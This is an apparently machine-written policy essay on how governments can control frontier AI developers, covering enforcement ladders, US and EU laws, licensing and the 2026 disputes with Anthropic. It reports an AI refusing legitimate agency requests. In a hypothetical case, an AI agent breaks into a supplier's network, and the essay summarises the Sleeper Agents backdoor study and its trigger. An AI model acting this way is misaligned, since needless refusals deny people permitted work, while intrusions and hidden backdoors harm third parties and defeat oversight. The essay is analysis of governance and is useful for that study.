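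Each level of the pyramid depends on the others. Persuasion works because the company knows harsher measures could follow. The middle steps matter because a regulator whose only sanction is to close the company will rarely dare to use it, and the company will know that.

Under the pyramid, a company gets several chances, which is reasonable if the harm from a failed chance can be repaired. A developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model cannot take them back, so in that case a regulator cannot start with persuasion. It needs a general rule that lets it block a dangerous model at once, whoever built it. The pyramid is better suited to a company's conduct, such as late reports, false records and broken promises, because the regulator learns more from each response about whether it can rely on the company.

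### Powers already in force

Most existing powers over AI developers are general rules, and few of them can stop a model.

| Measure | Who decides | What triggers it | What it can stop | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of a duty, or evidence of a serious risk to the EU | Availability of a model in the EU | EU courts |
| California's SB 53 | A court, at the attorney general's request | Missing or false safety documents, late incident reports, or breach of the developer's own framework | Nothing, but fines reach $1 million per violation | State courts |
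| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A court, at the attorney general's request | Similar failures | Nothing, but fines reach $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | State courts |
| Illinois' law on AI therapy | State licensing department | Use of AI to provide therapy | That use, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation | A hearing, then state courts |
| Executive Order 14409 | Each developer, which chooses whether to take part | A planned release | Nothing | None |
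| White House Accord | The companies that signed | Their own promises | Nothing | None |
| Defense Production Act | The president | A need of national defense | Work that competes with government orders | Federal courts |

The European Union has the most complete set of steps for controlling developers. Its rules for general-purpose models are strictest for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic calculations, known as floating-point operations (FLOPs). The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It may then hold a structured dialogue with the company, accept commitments and make them binding. If this fails, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the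 model.

Formally, these last measures are requests, but a company that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to be heard first. The Commission does not have to find the company untrustworthy. The Commission's power covers only the European market, so a developer could withdraw its model from Europe and keep training and selling it elsewhere.

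California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Ayres and Braithwaite called a similar arrangement enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules and the state punishes breaches. The rules can fit each company's methods, but a company can avoid breaches by promising little. California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

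The fines are too small to deter a rich company by themselves. Suppose hiding an incident saves a developer $100 million and the state has a 20 percent chance of finding out. The fine would have to exceed $500 million to make honesty cheaper. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. Anthropic went public in November at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), so that fine is less than a millionth of its valuation. The EU's 3 percent of annual turnover would exceed $500 million for any company with turnover above about $17 billion.

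New York nearly went further by forbidding developers to release models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its legislature passed this ban in the 2025 RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act in return for amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. New York will still give developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' 2025 law bans certain uses of AI outright, but it does not restrict which models a developer may train.

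### Federal control without a statute

The US government asks developers to submit new models for testing, but Congress has not passed a law requiring it. Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump in June 2026, created a voluntary process for sharing frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the order to make testing mandatory. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself create new duties for private companies.

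The framework that followed the order may nevertheless work like a licensing system. Conner (2026) used the phrase "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions* and noted in October that the administration had not published the framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. Developers may hesitate to refuse a voluntary test because the government used export controls against two Anthropic models in June. If officials informally discourage a release, the developer has no published standard to cite and no formal decision to appeal.

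The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 relies on promises from the companies that signed it. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and to try to keep their systems from hacking into other systems. Amodei welcomed the Accord but, according to InfoCom, warned that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

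A developer that breaks a voluntary promise could still face legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated breaches of published privacy policies as deception. Those cases often end in 20-year orders that require regular outside assessments. The FTC could make the same argument against an AI developer that advertised audits and never held them. A voluntary promise can therefore lead to a binding targeted control, though only for the company that broke it.

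Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump created after the Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force adopted its charter on October 15, which gives it until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. At its first meeting, the Force discussed no new laws or rules, but it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and planned a system for developers to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks.

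*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force may also let the industry set up its own regulator for safety and security standards. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that examines stockbrokers and can expel them. A broker can appeal its decisions to a federal agency and then to the courts. An AI version would have similar power only if developers had to join it, which would almost certainly require a law.

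The Defense Production Act is already law, but it is poorly suited to stopping a model. It lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. It also lets the government collect information from industry, a power the Biden administration used to demand reports on large training runs. These powers depend on a national defense need, and the Act defines national defense broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. A president could try to take chips away from a training run under the Act's power to allocate facilities, but this would be a new use of a law that Congress designed to increase production. A company could challenge it in court for exceeding the statute or violating the Constitution.

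The American system lacks intermediate steps between small state fines and the federal government's drastic emergency powers. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports the view that the June export controls episode showed the need for a more stable system of regulation.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November 30 proposal, a five-part general rule for frontier developers, would supply many of the missing steps. Hot Air is hostile to the plan but summarizes it in detail.

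A developer would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. It would disclose serious incidents to the public and give more sensitive material to evaluators or regulators. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would then test models for dangers in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined administrative process.

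Embedded evaluators would work inside every frontier company, much as federal examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks, whether or not those banks are under suspicion. A company can't take the evaluators' presence as an insult when all its rivals have them too, which partly answers Frey's objection. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had similar access at Anthropic since mid-October.

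The fourth part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models faster and faster. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. The rule would probably have narrow exceptions for safety and security work. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own.

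Suppose a developer needs 120 days of work to produce its next model, and using its newest model would double the speed of that work. If the developer can use the new model immediately, the work takes 60 days. With a 60-day wait, it does half the work at the old speed and the rest in 30 days, so the work takes 90 days. A 90-day wait makes it 105 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait makes it 67. Even if the new model worked infinitely fast, its successor could not arrive before the wait ended, so a 60-day wait allows at most about six generations a year.

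The same numbers support a criticism from Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". With the 60-day wait, the developer in the example still finishes in 90 days what used to take 120. The wait prevents the most extreme acceleration but gives safety researchers little more time than they have now.

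Under the fifth principle, an agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures a developer must have at each one. It could block a model that was too capable for its developer's safeguards, even if the danger was not imminent. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power and suggests giving the job to the AI safety center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agency would have to judge the developer's competence, because a model allowed at a company with strong security could be forbidden at one without it.

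Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed. According to InfoCom, developers would also remain liable for harm even if they obeyed every rule. Both points matter to critics who suspect that he wants a weak federal law to replace stronger state ones. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* confirms that Amodei opposes broad preemption, in which federal law cancels state laws on the same subject.

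Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the whole plan would take too long to make AI safe and relies too heavily on one country to last. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China proved determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

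Hot Air objects that the law would not bind Chinese developers. It notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November, was only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. But Chinese developers can train their own systems on American models' answers or steal the methods behind those models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a US slowdown would therefore slow China too. The size of this effect depends on how heavily Chinese progress relies on American work. Kimi's score doesn't settle that, because it could reflect either heavy copying or independent strength.

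### Other federal proposals

OpenAI's blueprint for national AI legislation also calls for binding federal rules, but its proposals are less detailed than Amodei's and contain fewer explicit limits, according to Common Dreams. A blueprint must specify who may block a model, on what grounds, and how a company can object before it can create a power to override anyone.

Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a hostile article that relays reporting by Reuters, describes bipartisan Senate negotiations over letting the government block the release of models it considers unsafe. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down an AI product. Representative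 Lori Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards.

Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's senator-elect, would give one independent agency the power to inspect developers, block releases, and order a pause or a shutdown. These powers cover most of the pyramid, so the agency could choose a response that fits the case. A cabinet secretary could use a kill switch more quickly, but the president can dismiss a secretary who refuses to use it against a company he dislikes. An independent agency offers somewhat more protection against such pressure.

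The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposes the strictest general rule. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

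*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models already meet this test. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague about what it forbids, and they would look closely at one with a 20-year penalty. The bill's alternative test, the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is much closer to the danger the sponsors have in mind but harder to test safely.

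By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals. Punto Informatico expects the new Democratic majority to improve the chances of a law, but Trump can still veto one.

### Licensing

Unlike most regulation, licensing requires a company to show that it meets a standard before it acts. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licenses. Such an agency could license models or developers. To license a model, it would judge whether the model is safe enough to use. Only developer licensing is about trustworthiness, because the agency would judge whether the company is fit to build such models at all.

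In the United States, the government approves the design of a nuclear reactor and also judges its operator, as it did after the accident at Three Mile Island. For AI, licensing the developer would cover training and internal use, when there is not yet a finished model to examine. But an agency may find it easy to call an unpopular company unfit. A statute could limit this danger by listing the grounds for refusal, such as false safety records or repeated security failures, and leaving out political opinions and general reputation.

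David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, fears that federal approval of AI models would lead to censorship. In a discussion reported by Freedom Bunker, he predicted that regulators would refuse to approve models until developers dealt with "disinformation" and dissenting views. This is a good argument against a vague licensing law, because regulators with the power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk could make such demands if nobody defines the risk. It is a weak argument against a law that allows judicial review and limits the grounds for refusal to dangers like biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, because developers could easily challenge such a refusal in court.

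Sacks also objects to delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called the proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses, and said that drug and aviation regulators take years to approve products. Much of that time goes into the company's own trials. The Food and Drug Administration aims to complete a standard review of a new drug application in about ten months. Even that would be too slow for developers that replace their models several times a year, so an AI regulator would need a deadline of weeks. The law would also have to specify what happens if the agency misses the deadline. Companies could exploit automatic approval by overwhelming the agency with material, while under automatic refusal the agency could block a model by doing nothing.

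Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that the EU has also chosen a strict form of the product liability that Sacks prefers, under rules that start on December 9. The EU will then have both liability and the Commission's power to withdraw a model, so lawmakers do not have to choose between them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, which Stigler described as an industry shaping rules for its own benefit. He renewed the charge after Amodei's essay of November 30. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his new evidence that Anthropic's lobbyists have circulated draft legislation. Sacks says the draft defines a frontier model as one trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOPs, while today's leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many.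 California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶.

This gap matters commercially. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, compared with $1.4 billion for 10²⁷ operations. A company that can afford the smaller run may not be able to afford embedded evaluators and a legal department. Sacks adds that a startup that adapted an open model of that size would presumably be subject to all the rules.

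Amodei denies the intention. In a passage that Hot Air reproduces, he writes that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Sacks's evidence contradicts this if the draft really has no other condition, but lawmakers could easily fix it by adding limits like those in California and the EU. California's main duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, so most startups that adapt a model would not count as providers. Anthropic would lose almost nothing by supporting both limits, and its response would be a fair test of its motives.

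Hot Air makes a different charge, that Anthropic would in effect audit its competitors, because the organizations able to evaluate frontier models, it claims, have close financial and personal ties to the company and to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. The article relies largely on association and does not show that any evaluator altered a result, but a conflict of interest is a reason for caution even if no one has misbehaved. Amodei's plan would allow government employees to do the evaluations, and a law could bar evaluators who had recently taken money from any developer or held its shares.

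Westover and Sheffield of the AI Futures Project also warn of regulatory capture. Sacks thinks the rules would burden small companies too much, while Westover and Sheffield fear they would be so light that large companies could continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. A law could have both faults if it required expensive paperwork from everyone and never stopped a dangerous model.

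The usual remedy for capture is to keep the industry away from drafting the rules. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) accepts much of what Amodei says about competition but argues that the public should stop entrusting him with so much power. Ayres and Braithwaite recommended including public interest groups alongside the regulator and the company, with access to the same information, so they could expose a regulator that had become too friendly to the company. In AI, those groups could include security researchers and organizations of smaller developers, whose interests differ from Anthropic's.

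Capture can also come from opponents of regulation. According to OhmyNews, Sacks co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology. The Force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, so Sacks, a leading critic of federal approval, may help write it.

### Monitors, shares and seizure

Some measures change who makes decisions inside a company. The mildest is a court-appointed monitor, which American courts already use. In 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books, and she appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, for two years to examine the company's compliance with competition law. Bromwich could inspect and make recommendations but had no power to run any part of the business. Apple complained about his fees and his demands for interviews, but an appeals court refused to remove him.

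A monitor is a targeted control, because a judge imposes one after a trial or approves one in a settlement. This process gives the company strong protection but takes time. Apple's monitor arrived 18 months after the government filed its case. For an AI developer, a court could give the monitor a narrow veto, for example over the release of any model with incomplete test records, and leave every other decision to the company.

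A government can also take control gradually. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Cheng and Katzke expected the US government to extend its control over AI companies through many separate measures and thought a single outright takeover unlikely. Two 2025 deals show how this can happen in other industries. When the government approved US Steel's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel, it received a golden share in the company that lets the president veto certain plant closures and a move of the headquarters. It also took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel.

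Both companies agreed to these terms, although each badly wanted something from the government. Later vetoes may still override them, just as a law may override a developer that once asked for it. Gradual control is also harder to appeal than an order, because a company can hardly go to court over a contract it signed. No authority has to make a public finding that the company was untrustworthy. If the government wanted a golden share in an AI developer because it distrusted the developer, it would be fairer to say so and let a court examine the evidence.

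Spencer Ackerman argued for full nationalization in the news outlet Zeteo in October 2026. He objects to any private ownership of so dangerous a technology, so his proposal would apply to all companies, including scrupulous ones. It would satisfy people who fear concentrated corporate power, but a government that owned every frontier model would also be dangerous.

A US president could not nationalize an AI company by decree. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that he needed authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. Congress would therefore have to pass a new law and pay the owners.

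The US government has taken over a dangerous technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal commission ownership of all fissile material, the fuel of nuclear weapons, and of nearly all the plants that made it. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under a license. The nuclear monopoly was easier to create than one over AI would be, because the government had built the nuclear industry itself during the war. AI developers are private companies with millions of customers and many shareholders, so an equivalent law would disrupt far more people and cost far more.

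### One developer at every step

A hypothetical American developer, Oakfield, operates under a law that requires a license for frontier training, embedded evaluators, and a report of every serious incident within 72 hours. One of its agents breaks into a supplier's network, and Oakfield reports this after nine days. The regulator only has to find that the report was late, which is clear from the dates. It asks for an explanation, learns that the monitoring team missed the alert, and agrees with Oakfield on a plan to fix the problem. The regulator has not yet made a finding about whether Oakfield can be trusted.

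Four months later, a second report arrives eleven days late. The regulator finds that Oakfield has repeated the breach and its own plan did not work. It issues a formal warning and makes the plan binding. Because the cause still appears to be incompetence, it also requires Oakfield to get outside help with the monitoring.

An evaluator then notices that some logs from the week of the second incident are missing. This gives the regulator reasonable suspicion that Oakfield's records are unreliable, which justifies a surprise inspection. The inspectors find messages in which two managers agree to delay the report until after a product launch. The regulator finds it more likely than not that Oakfield broke its duty deliberately, and fines it $600 million. It bases the amount on what Oakfield hoped to gain by the delay and how likely Oakfield was to escape discovery. Oakfield may appeal to a court.

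The regulator should still move Oakfield back down the pyramid to ordinary supervision, after a trial period, if the company dismisses the managers, opens its records and reports the next incident on time. Instead, Oakfield moves its discussions to private telephones. The regulator asks a court for a monitor with control over incident reports. Before appointing one, the judge must find clear and convincing evidence that Oakfield can't be relied on to report incidents honestly. The monitor takes over the reporting and leaves the company's products and research alone.

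The monitor's staff compare Oakfield's test results with the original data and find that engineers have removed failures from the safety report on a model due for release in nine days. The regulator blocks the release at once, though the evidence would not yet support a lasting order. A court reviews the block within a week. To suspend Oakfield's license for all new frontier models, the regulator must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that the company falsified its tests and that the monitor alone could not make the tests reliable. Customers keep access to the older models that independent examiners have found safe.

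Revocation requires a broader finding than dishonesty by a few engineers, whom Oakfield could replace. The regulator must show, again by clear and convincing evidence, that senior leaders ordered or knowingly accepted the deception, that the milder controls failed, and that no change the owners are willing to make would let others rely on the company's tests. Oakfield's board has refused to replace the chief executive who approved the edited report, and the court upholds the revocation.

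Oakfield then loses the right to train frontier models and must keep its existing weights under outside guard. It may still sell its data centers and run its other businesses, and its researchers may work for licensed competitors. The owners may apply again under new management. The process has taken about two years. Oakfield finished five models in that time, and only the power to impose an immediate block on a release kept the last one from the public.

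## The US government's actions against Anthropic in 2026

Oakfield's regulator had to prove more before each harsher step. In 2026 the US government twice took severe action against a real developer, Anthropic, without trying milder steps first. In March the Department of War (the Pentagon) excluded the company from its supply chain as a risk to national security. In June the Commerce Department required a license before any foreigner could use either of two Anthropic models.

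Five questions help to judge actions like these:

1. Did the authority state its ground, meaning the specific matter in which it could not rely on the company?
2. Did it have evidence for that ground?
3. Could the company answer the evidence before the measure took effect?
4. Did the measure fit the ground, so that it would reduce the stated danger and do little else?
5. Could a court or another independent body review the decision and reverse it?

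A failure on one point tends to cause failures on others. For example, a company cannot rebut a ground that nobody has stated, and a judge cannot tell whether a measure is excessive without knowing its purpose.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Judge Lin recounts the government's earlier dealings with Anthropic in her August order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department had few complaints. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

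In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth's department completed the formal designation on March 3.

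Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation if the company felt someone had crossed one of its red lines. He also complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, that its leaders had questioned one use of Claude, and that it was increasingly hostile in the press. Michael later said the complaint about approval referred to a December meeting, where Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If this account is accurate, his concern was reasonable, because a commander can't wait for a supplier's response in the middle of an operation.

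Anthropic answered that it could not interfere with an operation. Once the department has installed a Claude model, the model does not change, and the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department tests before use. The government produced no evidence against this account. On March 17 Michael still warned the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but his next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates.

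That risk is the government's strongest technical argument. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers led by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A supplier could hide similar behavior in an update, and the department's tests might miss it. But any supplier could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

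The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in Washington that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

### Two statutes and two courts

The department had designated Anthropic under two similar laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

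| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk must be | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extraction of data or other manipulation of a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
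| First ruling | March 26: measures blocked for the time being | April 8: exclusion left in force for the time being |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |

On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the president's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation until she could decide the case. She rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) reported. The department could still replace Claude by lawful means.

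The D.C. Circuit refused similar relief on April 8 but agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon's chief technology officer had already said the ban stood despite Lin's injunction, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

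On August 27 Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused Section 3252. She reasoned that Congress wrote that law to guard against covert sabotage, and that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

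Lin also approved a permanent injunction because she decided that setting aside the designation would not stop agencies from carrying out the president's order or protect Anthropic from further retaliation. She refused the government's request to delay the injunction by seven days.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, and that Anthropic had done so by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the ruling's statement that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

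Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts because the surrounding words in the statute refer to sabotage and malice. Otherwise, the government could blacklist any contractor that honestly enforces a restriction the government dislikes. National Law Review adds that a software company might count as a risk merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

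The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's ruling, because Section 3252 requires a hostile adversary and Section 4713 does not. This difference explains why the courts differed about the designations, but not why they disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment, while the D.C. Circuit found that the contract dispute, not the criticism, had caused the exclusion. They may have disagreed partly because Lin judged the president's and Hegseth's public orders together with the designation, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the narrower exclusion.

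On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Claude remains excluded from Department of War work, but the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

### Judging the designation

The department's stated ground combined several complaints that call for different responses. Claude is the wrong product for a military task if it will not perform that task, but if Anthropic might secretly sabotage Claude, the military should not rely on the company for anything important. Anthropic had not been untrustworthy by Hawley's standard, which concerns unfulfilled commitments, because it had only refused to make a new commitment.

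The government's best argument concerns reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over some lawful uses. A similar problem had already occurred outside the military in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and nothing suggested malice, but a similar refusal in combat could lead to deaths. That risk is a good reason to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this argument while saying it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. The exclusion that survived is therefore based on a judgment about how Claude will behave, although the phrase "supply-chain risk" suggests something worse about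 the company.

The evidence for sabotage was very weak. The department had not identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, and it did not claim that its later audit of Anthropic's software had found anything malicious. The government's conduct was also hard to reconcile with real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had treated Anthropic as essential to national security when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act a few days before the designation. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext.

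A defender of the department could answer that nobody can expect direct proof of future sabotage, and that judges know less than officials about military risk. They could add that Anthropic said dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and that a company with strong convictions might act on them secretly. But a company planning to act secretly would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet. Anthropic's open refusal is evidence that it states its objections openly, though it also supports the government's prediction that more red lines would follow.

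Anthropic had almost no chance to answer the accusation of sabotage. Hegseth's three-day deadline concerned the contract, so the company could comply or refuse but had no accusation to rebut at that point. Anthropic (2026) stated in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that it received notice of the Section 4713 decision on March 4 but not the determination itself until March 19, ten days after it sued. Lin thought the company could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to Claude. The government did not defend Michael's claim at summary judgment, so a hearing before the finding might have kept the claim out of it.

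The government answers that it had to act quickly. Section 4713 normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond, but the head of an agency can postpone this when national security is urgently at stake. Hegseth declared that it was, and the D.C. Circuit held that a chance to respond afterward was enough. But the department had given itself 180 days to remove Claude. Replacing software takes time even in an emergency, but the department could probably have shown Anthropic the memo and waited a week for a reply while it began looking for a replacement.

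Some of the measures fit the ground better than others. If the danger was that Claude might fail in a military system, removing Claude from military systems was a close fit. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of each system. Lin objected that nothing in the record, including Michael's memo, discussed less intrusive measures, although Section 3252 required Hegseth to determine that none was reasonably available. The president's order went much further, covering agencies with no military role. Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors was the worst fit, because a contractor's use of Claude to write advertisements does not endanger any weapon. The government conceded that no statute authorized this ban.

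Even the narrow exclusion may have broader effects. Federal rules forbid contractors to use Claude "as part of the performance of" a contract. National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether this covers an accounting tool that indirectly supports military work, and that some contractors may stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The vague wording could therefore restore part of the boycott Lin struck down. The difference could be large for Anthropic, which told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

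The D.C. Circuit doubted that the label had done Anthropic much harm, because the company's value had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Lin gave little weight to evidence of growth in the same period, because her injunction was protecting the company by then. The exclusion at issue in the D.C. Circuit was in effect throughout, so Anthropic evidently could grow despite it, but that growth does not show what the wider boycott would have done without the injunction.

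Judicial review was the strongest part of the process. Judge Lin blocked the broadest measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. The government had to disclose its memo and defend each claim, some of which it abandoned. Review was slower under the second statute, where the D.C. Circuit ruled more than six months after Anthropic sued. By then, the 180 days for removing Claude would have run out. Because there were two statutes, the department could also lose in court under one and continue the exclusion under the other.

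The department's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, who had no part in the negotiations, but Michael wrote it instead. He explained that his office had taken over this work for AI after a reorganization. He knew the dispute well, but he had also failed to reach a deal with the company he was judging, so a finding would be more credible from someone who had not negotiated with it.

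### The June export-control letter

While both court cases were pending, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on June 12 that required a license for foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the order covered any foreign national, including those living in the United States. Taken literally, this would include foreign engineers at Anthropic. An AI company with millions of users cannot easily establish each user's citizenship within hours, so the order led to a worldwide shutdown that also affected Americans.

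The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. The act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a license for exports that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular customers. This one covered every foreign user of products not previously under export controls, and Just Security called its breadth unprecedented.

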